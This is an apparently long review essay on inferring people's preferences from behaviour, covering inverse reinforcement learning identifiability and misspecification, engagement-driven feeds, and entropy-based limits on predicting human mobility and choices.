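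Watching people in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to identify a reward function, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. Researchers can also assume that they already know the reward for one action in every state. With two actions per state, there are two rewards to find but only one observed number (the probability of turning left), so fixing one reward allows the other to be calculated. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model still fits past behaviour perfectly, but its forecasts for new conditions may be wrong.

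### Any preference can explain any behaviour

Watching the two walkers from the junction in more places would eventually tell them apart. On a street with both the café and the library on the left, the café-lover goes left and the perverse library-lover goes right. But no amount of watching would distinguish the café-lover from someone who wants to be as far from the café as possible and always plans as if they wanted to be as close to it as possible, because the two behave identically in every environment.

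Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a general result. They describe a person by two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with a policy π if the planner produces that policy from the reward function:

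p(R) = π

An observer who already knows the policy and the environment perfectly can predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching. The only task left is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. Here, the extra assumption needed is about how people turn what they want into what they do.

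An assistant might hope to limit the damage by acting cautiously. To measure the damage, let the regret of a policy be the reward that the best policy would earn minus the reward that this one earns:

Reg(π, R)(s) = V*(s) − V^π(s)

Both values are expected totals under R, starting from state s. If the assistant knows nothing about R, then whatever policy it follows, some reward function gives it at least half the greatest regret possible:

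max over R of Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)(s))

A choice between two actions shows where the half comes from. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1. The worst mistake is to take an action worth −1 when the other is worth 1, for a regret of 2. An assistant that always picks the first action risks that full regret. One that tosses a coin would get 0 on average when it could have got 1, so its expected regret is 1, half as much. Without information about the person's preferences, no assistant can guarantee a lower expected regret.

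The bound describes the worst case, so an assistant won't necessarily do this badly. It is also the less original part of the paper. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, pointed out that Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved the same theorem for systems with a corrupted reward signal, and the published version credits them.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

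Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem raised by the first theorem. Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Doing the same here seems natural, because a planner that turns a love of libraries into trips to the café looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument against this relies on three compatible pairs that they call degenerate.

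| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about a walker who turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Outputs the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing, and turns left anyway |
| (p_g, R_π) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to turn left for its own sake |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Hates turning left, and always does what they hate most |

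An assistant that believed the first pair would have no reason to help the person. One that believed the second would think the person's life was already perfect, and one that believed the third would try to prevent everything the person does.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair produces the person's policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair can be written by adding a few lines to a program for the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore all close to the minimum complexity, and a preference for simplicity can't rule them out.

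We also cannot distinguish a preference from its opposite by favouring simpler explanations. If a reward function and a planner together describe a person sensibly, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back before planning. The new pair predicts the same behaviour, and its description is only slightly longer.

They also conjecture that any sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair has to specify how biased a person is in every situation. For instance, people will pay more for an item after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair must also specify which of these choices are mistakes. Cultures, and people within one culture, disagree about that, so the answer includes information that isn't in the behaviour.

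The conjecture is the weakest step, but the central conclusion doesn't depend on it. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may contain something like their goals and their way of pursuing them, since that may be how brains produce behaviour. If so, the sensible pair would also be close to the minimum. But it would still only tie with the degenerate pairs and with its own opposite, so the observer would need some other reason to choose it.

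### Testing the argument

Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct description of a person and every other description takes millions of characters. Choosing the shortest program would then give the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number take little code. This seems fair, because whoever designed such an exceptional language would already need to know the person's preferences.

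Even with this restriction, the argument depends on a constant, the most that these operations can add to a program's length. The NIPS reviewer complained that the submitted version set no upper limit on it. If the constant is large, "among the simplest" could cover an enormous number of pairs. The published version still relies on intuition about its size. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity, but counting a program's running time does not remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out the three pairs in the table, but someone could build a similar pair by using one of those pairs in half of all situations and another in the rest.

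A more practical reply is that nobody needs to be this agnostic. A modest assumption about rationality, such as that people move towards what they want more often than away from it, excludes the third degenerate pair and the walker with a β of −1. Assuming also that people care where their actions lead, and not only about the actions themselves, excludes the first two pairs. Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a person is noisily rational, an observer who assumes the wrong β will still infer a reward function that ranks all policies correctly, provided that the true and assumed values of β are both positive.

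Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. They take this as support for their view. Since their theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that even a very powerful learner would need them.

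*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the result, compares rival accounts of a person's preferences to general relativity and a theory in which invisible angels push particles exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour either theory, and a physicist could use either one to make predictions. But the choice between accounts of a person's preferences matters a great deal, because a machine that acts on one may do the opposite of what it would do on the other.

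Even if people are assumed to be mostly rational, non-degenerate accounts of what a person wants can still disagree a lot. One commenter on the post describes someone who drinks coffee every morning. An observer could decide that the coffee is a mistake the person would like help to avoid, or could equally decide that the mistake is not taking heroin, since the person would want it after trying it. Both accounts can fit everything the person has done so far, but they differ over which choices count as errors.

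Evidence other than behaviour might help show what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in, either because she wants his money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the pair. She acts the same way in both cases, but a program for the first Alice would estimate her chances from the cards, and a program for the second from Bob's manner. Someone who could read the program could tell which motive she had. For a real person, they would first have to work out what each part of the brain represents, which requires further assumptions.

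### Modelling people's mistakes

Several researchers have tried to use psychology to supply the missing assumptions. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences and particular planning biases together. One of these biases is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more slowly.

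Suppose the researcher with the harsh reviews gets 6 units of reward from an evening of videos, or 10 units a day later from an evening of revision, and divides each reward by one plus the delay in days. A week ahead, the videos are worth 6/8, or 0.75, and the revision is worth 10/9, or 1.11, so the researcher plans to revise. When the evening comes, the videos are worth 6 and the revision 5. An observer who assumes noisy rationality sees the researcher repeatedly choose videos and concludes that the researcher values them more than revision. Random mistakes would average out over many evenings, but this one recurs, so more data makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting can conclude that the researcher values revision more, especially if the researcher installs software to block the video site.

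That is an improvement, but it assumes that the plan made a week ahead is the better guide to what the researcher wants. Most people would probably agree, but the log alone can't justify that assumption. The same data could also fit the view that advance plans express guilt and only the evening's choice is sincere.

Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that this work learned the model of the person and the reward function in separate steps, and that the approach faced significant practical difficulties. Such a method still needs a starting point, such as tasks where the researchers already know the reward, or a model of a noisily rational person that it adjusts to fit the real one.

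People also get better with practice, so their early choices may be poor evidence of what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. They assume either that the learner's choices approach noisy rationality over time or that the learner satisfies a condition called no regret, meaning that their average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. They prove that the observer can recover the learner's preferences with guaranteed accuracy in some of these cases, but that no method can guarantee this in others.

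### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that an observer who assumes noisy rationality will correctly infer which policies are best as long as the person takes the best action in each state more often than any other, even if the pattern of mistakes is quite different from the one assumed. An observer who assumes that people never make mistakes has no such guarantee. The observer who assumes noisy rationality can rank all the other policies correctly only if the person really follows the exponential formula.

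The same results showed that the observer must know the person's discount factor and the effects of actions exactly. Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct preferences. Two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that it might not. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1. An error in the discount factor or about the effects of actions, however small, can put the inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, and they describe reward functions that far apart as nearly unrelated.

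For example, someone who cares only about money, and whose daily discount factor is 0.91, will gladly lend £90 today to receive £100 tomorrow, because that £100 is worth £91 to them today. An observer who believes the discount factor is 0.90 calculates that the lender gains nothing, and has to explain their eagerness some other way, perhaps by deciding that they enjoy lending. The mistake is small here, but it becomes large if nearly everything the person does involves similar trades between the present and the future. Estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so an error of 0.01 would be a good result.

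Slight errors about the behaviour itself can also lead to wrong conclusions about what a person wants. A walker who barely prefers the café might turn left 50.1 per cent of the time, and one who barely prefers the library 49.9 per cent. A tiny error in measuring how often either walker turns left would reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function has this weakness.

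These theorems concern guarantees, and the reward functions that break a guarantee may be rare. A mistake about someone who barely cares about the outcome also does that person little harm. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out implausible reward functions in advance might avoid some of the problems, provided the true one isn't ruled out too. They also cite experiments in which Lawrence Chan and colleagues simulated many biases from the psychological literature. Wrong models of the person led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. So better psychology seems to help in practice, though no one can say in advance how good it has to be.

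Inferred preferences can also be useful without being exactly right. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference model for Google Maps that was trained on 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Route recommendation is close to the best case for the method, because roads change slowly and most drivers want to reach their destination.

### Impulses and considered preferences

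Many online feeds choose what to show by predicting what a user will click on, watch or reply to, and treat a correct prediction as a sign that the user wanted the item. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten a whole bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

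The model divides a user into an impulsive part, system 1, and a forward-looking part, system 2. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q, and otherwise has had enough for that visit. But with probability p the item also tempts system 1, and the user moves on to the next one before system 2 can decide whether to continue. A worthwhile item gives system 2 an average value of v, and for each item the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. Once system 2 has had enough, further items give it nothing, and the user still gives up W for each one.

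A visit therefore contains 1 / (1 − q) worthwhile items on average, followed by p / (1 − p) unwanted ones. The average value of a visit to system 2 is:

(v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The table applies this to four versions of a feed, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Version of the feed | q | p | Average items per visit | Average value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
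| More worth staying for | 12/13 (about 0.923) | 0.5 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.90 | 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

The second and third versions lengthen visits by the same amount, so a company that measured only the length of visits would consider them equally successful, even though one makes the user better off and the other removes most of the benefit. The fourth would lengthen visits further, but the user, deciding with system 2, foresees this and stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

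In this model, the company wants to make users happy and fails only because it misreads their behaviour. Better forecasts of the next click would not help it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of other data about users could help, if the company interprets it with a model of users' inner conflict. They also state that they count system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say every such method needs.

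Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's feed showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets the site's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering for two minutes. Participants saw both sets of tweets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

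Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, engagement conflicted with stated preferences. The differences in preference are modest, and the overall result suggests that engagement carries some information about what people want.

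Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest out of roughly twenty. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So people's stated preferences may not be the ones they would hold on reflection. Answering a survey is also behaviour, and it has its own biases.

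The study captured only one moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed was also not a neutral baseline, because the algorithm had already influenced whom people chose to follow.

### Whether there is a fixed preference to find

All the work so far assumes that a person has a definite set of preferences, even if behaviour reveals it poorly. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that people often construct preferences as they go, from values that may have no common scale. A researcher torn between finishing a paper and visiting a sick friend may neither rank one above the other nor consider them equal. A reward function gives each option a number, so it implies a ranking that the researcher doesn't have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that, rather than preferences,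 AI systems should follow standards that suit their role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected could agree on.

Some of the evidence Armstrong and Mindermann cite to show that preferences are complicated also supports this more radical view. People give different accounts of their own values when an interviewer changes the order of the questions. In a study of risky choices, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one. If each answer depends on how someone asks, people may have no answer beforehand for an observer to recover.

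The objection is less convincing for preferences that people hold however the question is phrased, such as almost everyone's preference not to be hit by a car. It is most convincing for things people have seldom thought about, such as the price of an unfamiliar bottle of wine. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for such goods. Someone who knew the digits could have predicted the bids more accurately, even if the bidders had no price in mind until the experimenters asked.

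## Estimates of how predictable people are

Researchers can estimate how predictable a person is without knowing what the person wants or building a program to make the predictions. Predictability here means the highest accuracy that any method could reach on a particular task. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review by Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), knowing this maximum helps researchers decide whether to work on a better program. The work is worthwhile if the best existing program falls far short of the maximum, but would gain little if that program is already close to it, even if its accuracy is low.

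### How compression gives a ceiling

The calculation starts with entropy, which measures how uncertain an observer is about the next item in a log. If the possible next items have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is:

S = −(p₁ log2 p₁ + p₂ log2 p₂ + …)

Two equally likely places give an entropy of 1 bit, and 64 give 6 bits. If one place has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

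Knowing the order of past visits can remove much of this uncertainty. Suppose someone alternates strictly between home and the office. An observer who knew only that each place accounts for half of the visits would have 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one. Knowing the order as well would reduce that to zero, whether or not the person likes the job.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real person, so researchers estimate the entropy from how well the log compresses. Compression programs save space by replacing repeated stretches with references to earlier ones, and a repetitive log therefore shrinks a lot. The usual method goes through the log entry by entry and finds the shortest stretch starting there that has not appeared before. Then:

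S ≈ log2(number of entries) / (average length of these stretches)

Twelve weeks of hourly locations make about 2,000 entries, and log2 of 2,000 is about 11. If a stretch has to last nearly 14 hours, on average, before it differs from everything earlier in the log, the entropy is about 11 divided by 14, or 0.8 bits.

Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, converts entropy into accuracy. Let Π be the probability that the observer's best guess is right, and let N be the number of places the person visits. To find out where the person went, the observer first has to learn whether the guess was right. That takes H(Π) bits on average, where H(Π) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability Π. If the guess was wrong, the observer must also learn which of the other N − 1 places it was, which takes at most log2(N − 1) bits. The ceiling is the value of Π that satisfies:

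S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log2(N − 1)

For an entropy of 0.8 bits and 74 places, the ceiling on accuracy is about 93 per cent. At that accuracy, the first term is 0.37 and the second is 0.43. At any higher accuracy, the two terms would add up to less than 0.8 bits.

To reach this ceiling, a person would need one favourite next place with a probability of 0.93 and 73 others that are all equally unlikely. Most people's habits look different. For example, a person might have two equally likely next places four times in five, and a next move that is certain the rest of the time. The entropy is again 0.8 bits, but the best possible accuracy is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 60 per cent. An entropy of S bits guarantees only that the best possible accuracy is at least 2^(−S), which is about 57 per cent here. The same entropy is therefore compatible with a wide range of accuracies, and the published figures are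 usually the top of that range.

### The 93 per cent estimate

The best-known estimate comes from *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010). The paper used three months of billing records for 50,000 phone users, which recorded the closest mobile tower each time someone used their phone. A tower covered about three square kilometres on average. The researchers divided time into hours and asked how well anyone could predict a user's tower in the next hour.

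The log had no location for a typical user in about 70 per cent of hours, because people make calls in bursts with long gaps between them. The researchers measured how the entropy estimate changed with the share of missing hours and extrapolated to a complete record. They checked this method on 100 people whose location they had for every hour. It worked well when less than 80 per cent of the record was missing, so they dropped the 5,000 users who were missing more than that.

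A typical user had an entropy of about 6 bits based only on the number of places they visited, equivalent to choosing at random among 64 places. Including the order and timing of visits reduced the entropy to 0.8 bits. The upper limits on predictability clustered tightly around 93 per cent. People who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as those who stayed within about ten kilometres, and neither age nor sex made a significant difference.

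Song and colleagues also tested a simple rule that guesses, for each hour of the week, the place where the user has most often been at that hour. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, rising to about 90 per cent at night and dropping around lunchtime and between six and seven in the evening. The 93 per cent figure was an estimate of what an unknown, ideal method might achieve, and no one had reached it. The simple rule's overall accuracy was already about three-quarters of that figure.

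### Staying put and going somewhere new

People tend to be where they were an hour ago, so a forecast for the next hour can often be right by assuming they stay put. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2018) distinguishes predicting where someone will be in the next time slot from predicting where they will go when they next move. It uses locations recorded every 15 minutes by the phones of 454 students in Copenhagen.

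The ceiling on accuracy was about 95 per cent for predicting a person's location over the next 15 minutes on a grid of 50-metre squares. A rule that always predicted no movement was right about 70 per cent of the time. A Markov chain, which learns where the person usually goes from each square, was about as accurate as that rule and did well for almost exactly the same people. The chain had mostly learned to predict that people would stay where they were.

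The researchers then excluded the times when students stayed where they were. They grouped the locations into places about the size of a large building, counted only stops longer than 15 minutes, and tried to predict which place a student would visit next. The upper limit on accuracy fell to 68 per cent. Guessing the student's most visited place was right about 30 per cent of the time, and the Markov chain was right about 40 per cent of the time. A model that also used the time of day and the day of the week scored below 45 per cent.

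Another analysis of the same project's data, covering 604 people, found nearly the same thing. With hourly slots and squares 1.7 kilometres wide, which is close to the resolution of the 2010 study, predicting that a person would stay put was right 88.3 per cent of the time, and the ceiling on accuracy was 95.5 per cent. For predicting the next place, guessing the one that had most often followed the current place was right 39.8 per cent of the time, and the ceiling was 71.1 per cent. The analysis also found that entropy estimates from incomplete logs were reliable only when at most half of the record was missing, which casts some doubt on estimates from phone bills with 70 per cent of the record missing.

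People's movements remain hard to predict partly because they keep going to new places. Cuttone and colleagues found that 20 to 25 per cent of the students' moves were to a place that had not appeared in their log before. About 70 per cent of the places a student visited appeared only once. The students visited around four new places a week, and the rate did not slow down over the year. A program that chooses from a list of known places will get every move to a new place wrong, so it can be right at most 75 to 80 per cent of the time.

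A program might at least predict that a person is about to go somewhere new. The best model Cuttone and colleagues tried predicted 65 per cent of such moves, but when it predicted one, it was right only 30 per cent of the time. The people studied were students, who change classrooms several times a week and may explore more than other people, so these figures could be lower for someone with a fixed workplace.

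### Why the estimates can be too high or too low

Fano's inequality treats all N places a person has visited as possible next stops. Someone who has been to both Beijing and Shanghai can't go from one to the other in five minutes, so the number of real options is smaller. In *A Refined Limit on the Predictability of Human Mobility* (2014), Smith, Wieser and colleagues replaced N with the number of places a person could reach in one step. They estimated this number from the log by counting the different places that had followed each location and taking the largest count.

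For a given entropy, the ceiling on predictability is lower when a person has fewer places to go. At 0.8 bits, it falls from 93 to 90 per cent if the person can reach 10 places instead of 74. This is because the same uncertainty is spread over fewer alternatives, so the most likely place must be less probable. The effect is much larger when the entropy is higher, as it was in the GPS records that Smith and colleagues used. They had enough data for 42 people and looked only at periods when someone was on a journey.

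| Width of each square | Time step | Original ceiling | Ceiling with reachable places only |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 m | 5 minutes | 85.8% | 74.5% |
| About 100 m | 60 minutes | 68.1% | 44.7% |
| About 800 m | 5 minutes | 94.9% | 92.2% |
| About 800 m | 60 minutes | 78.2% | 67.7% |
| About 6.4 km | 5 minutes | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| About 6.4 km | 60 minutes | 87.3% | 84.1% |

For squares about 100 metres wide, the correction lowered the ceiling by 11 to 24 percentage points, depending on the time step. Only 24 people had enough data for the hourly figure. The table also shows that the same people can be 97 per cent or 45 per cent predictable, depending on how large the squares are and how far ahead the observer has to predict.

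The correction counts only the moves that a person has already made, whereas the Copenhagen students went somewhere new on every fourth or fifth move. Using the largest count across all locations leaves some margin, but a short log could still make both the number of reachable places and the ceiling on predictability too low.

Compression causes an error in the opposite direction. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that compression-based estimates approach the true entropy very slowly as the log grows. Until they reach it, they usually overstate the entropy and so put the ceiling on predictability too low, especially for people who visit many places or have short logs.

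If a model exceeds an estimated ceiling, the estimate is too low. Lu, Wetter and colleagues (2013), in *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, analysed the phone records of 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire and estimated the ceiling at 88 per cent. Their Markov chains scored 87 per cent on one class of movement records and 95 per cent on another. The task was easy, because the models only had to predict the region where each person would end the day, but the second score is still well above the estimated ceiling.

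Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2018) report much larger violations in *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility*. They estimated the ceiling for three sets of location records, then trained seven kinds of model to predict the next place. The best was a recurrent neural network, which processes the records in order and retains information from earlier ones.

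| Where the records come from | People | Length | Estimated ceiling | Markov chain using the last two places | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 100 | 15 months | 50% | 47% | 76% |
| Lake Geneva | 185 | 24 months | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| Beijing | 182 | 36 months | 43% | 40% | 70% |

Kulkarni and colleagues' explanation is that movements far apart in the log depend on each other, and compression misses this. Suppose someone goes swimming on the first Saturday of each month. Compression looks for exact repeats of consecutive entries, so an unplanned coffee on the Friday breaks the match. A network with a long memory can ignore the coffee. To test the idea, they measured how much knowing one place in a log reveals about another place further along. This information faded slowly as the gap between entries grew, roughly as a power law, whereas in a typical Markov chain it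 fades exponentially. The longer version of their paper, *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (2019), adds that compression that makes better use of distant repeats gives a lower entropy for the same logs, and so a higher ceiling on predictability.

Some of the gap may have other causes. The researchers calculated one entropy per dataset instead of one per person, which may not suit people with very different habits. Still, a network beat the limit by 26 points in Lyon, so the limit was almost certainly wrong. The number of options biases the estimated limit upward and the compression biases it downward, and nobody knows which error is larger for any given dataset. It seems best to treat these figures as rough measures of how repetitive a log is.

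### When there are thousands of options

Fano's inequality is nearly useless for predicting what a user of a shop or streaming service will buy, watch or play next, because the user has far more options than a commuter does. If the user's next choice has an entropy of 5 bits, the ceiling on accuracy is about 39 per cent for a catalogue of 100 items and about 79 per cent for a catalogue of a million. If those 5 bits come from choosing evenly among 32 items, nobody can predict the choice correctly more than about 3 per cent of the time in either case.

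The inequality still holds in this example, because a user with one favourite at 79 per cent and the remaining probability spread thinly over a million items would have an entropy of 5 bits. But few users are like that, and adding unwanted items to the catalogue would raise the ceiling without making anyone more predictable. It is also unclear which items to count, because a service may first narrow a million items to a few hundred and then rank those.

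Xu, Ding and Li (2026), in *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems*, avoid the problem by using the floor instead of the ceiling. Their estimate is exp(−S), with S in natural units, which equals 2^(−S) with S in bits. The proof is short. No item is more probable than the most probable one, so −log p for every item is at least −log p for the favourite. Entropy is the average of −log p, so it too must be at least that large:

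S ≥ −log(p of the favourite), and therefore p of the favourite ≥ exp(−S)

The best possible guess is always the most likely item, so its accuracy is at least exp(−S). For a given S, this bound doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue.

They also estimate the entropy in another way. Their example, sample entropy, finds pairs of matching stretches in a user's log and checks how often the next items also match. If the next items match in 30 of every 100 pairs, the estimated predictability is 30 per cent.

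To test this, Xu, Ding and Li simulated users whose true predictability they could calculate. In one simulation, users choose from a small set of preferred items, which occasionally changes, and sometimes choose at random. In the other, users repeat their last item with a fixed probability and otherwise pick at random from the whole catalogue. The best possible accuracy can be calculated from these probabilities, assuming in the first simulation that the predictor knows which items the user currently prefers. They varied the randomness and measured each method's typical error (the square root of the average squared difference from the true value).

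They then tested the methods on 11 real datasets, including film ratings, music, groceries and online lessons. They trained 18 recommendation programs on each dataset and checked whether the methods ranked the datasets by difficulty in the same order as the best program's results did. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Method | Error, changing preferences | Error, repeated items | Rank correlation on real data |
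|---|---|---|---|
| Fano, whole catalogue | 0.395 | 0.278 | 0.864 |
| Fano, reachable items only | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.536 |
| Permutation entropy | 0.236 | 0.240 | −0.10 |
| exp(−S) | 0.078 | 0.027 | 0.914 |

Permutation entropy measures patterns of rising and falling numbers, so it does badly on item codes, whose numerical order means nothing. In a further simulation, the researchers enlarged the catalogue while holding the best possible accuracy constant. Both Fano estimates rose far above the true value. The new estimate, which is meant to be a lower bound, stayed roughly level and somewhat below the true value.

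The simulations are good evidence that the estimate does not drift with the size of the catalogue. The real data are less convincing because, with only 11 datasets, a few changes of rank could account for the difference between 0.914 and 0.864. The comparison also mixes two tasks, since the theory concerns a single best guess but Xu, Ding and Li scored a program as correct if the right item was anywhere in its top 20. They did this because first guesses were so often wrong. On a set of a million film ratings, the best program had the right film in its top 20 in 39 per cent of tests and in first place in 7 per cent. On three datasets, its first guess was essentially never right.

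The estimate is useful even if its exact value is uncertain. Users who prefer obscure items had lower estimated predictability, and the recommendation programs also did worse on them. When the researchers could add only a limited amount of training data, adding data from predictable users improved recommendations for other people more than adding the same amount from randomly chosen users.

### Outcomes years ahead

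A phone log contains thousands of observations of someone's routine, but a family's eviction six years from now would be a single event, with no earlier repeats from which to estimate how predictable it is. Researchers have tried to find the limits of predictability for such events by asking many people to predict them and measuring how accurate the best predictions are.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families with a 15-year-old child, including the child's school grades, eviction and whether the main carer had lost a job. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect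 ones. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

A contest can show only what the entrants managed, so a better method might have been possible. Ian Lundberg and colleagues looked for the causes of the failure in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), by interviewing 40 of the families at length. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

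average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Learning error comes from having data on too few families or using the wrong algorithm. Irreducible error would remain even if the teams knew the true average outcome for every combination of recorded answers, because families with the same answers still turn out differently. Some of this is due to things the survey left out or recorded too crudely, which a better survey could fix. The rest is due to later events that no survey of a nine-year-old could record, such as a parent falling ill three years afterwards.

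Denmark's national registers offer far more detail than a survey. Germans Savcisens and colleagues used them to train life2vec, a network that processes a life as a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, jobs and changes of address, much as a language model processes a sequence of words. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), they used life2vec to predict whether people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Its predictions were right about 78 per cent of the time, and it did better than the other methods they tried.

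Half of the people in the test had died, a far higher share than in the population, so the result is less different from an R² of 0.05 than it sounds. Suppose that 2 per cent of an age group will die within four years, and that the model is right about 78 per cent of those who die and 78 per cent of those who survive. Only about 7 per cent of the people predicted to die will do so. Death in middle age also often follows an illness already in the medical records. Eviction may have no such warning in the data, so success in predicting death is weak evidence that eviction can be predicted.

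### How other data change the ceiling

The same calculation gives different results depending on how people's movements are recorded. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) applied it to three location datasets. For users of Gowalla, an app for sharing visits to places, the ceilings peaked at around 40 per cent and varied widely. Twenty-three Gowalla users recorded no repeat visits to any place. They presumably did return to places such as their homes without recording it, so their ceilings reflect which visits they chose to share more than their actual movements.

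Extra information can also raise the ceiling on predictive accuracy. Suppose that someone goes to either the gym or a café after work, equally often and in no particular order. From the location log alone, the entropy is 1 bit and nobody can predict the next visit with better than 50 per cent accuracy. If the person's calendar lists the gym sessions, an observer who reads it can predict every visit. More information can never increase the average entropy of the next step, so the true ceiling either rises or stays the same. Smith and colleagues likewise note that their own limits apply only to predictions from movement data.

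Whether extra data help depends on what they contain. Cuttone and colleagues gave their model the students' recent calls and text messages, along with the number of Bluetooth devices nearby. None of this made its predictions much better than using the current place and the hour of the week. They suggest that emails, calendars and class timetables might do better, because these can reveal a change of plan before the person moves. Screen recordings capture much of this material.

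For these reasons, it is risky to follow Xu, Bi and colleagues' proposal to use a ceiling to decide when to stop improving a program. In Lyon, the Markov chain scored 47 per cent against an estimated ceiling of 50 per cent. A researcher following the proposal would have stopped there, but the neural network scored 76 per cent using the same kind of data.

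## Laboratory tests of models that predict human choices

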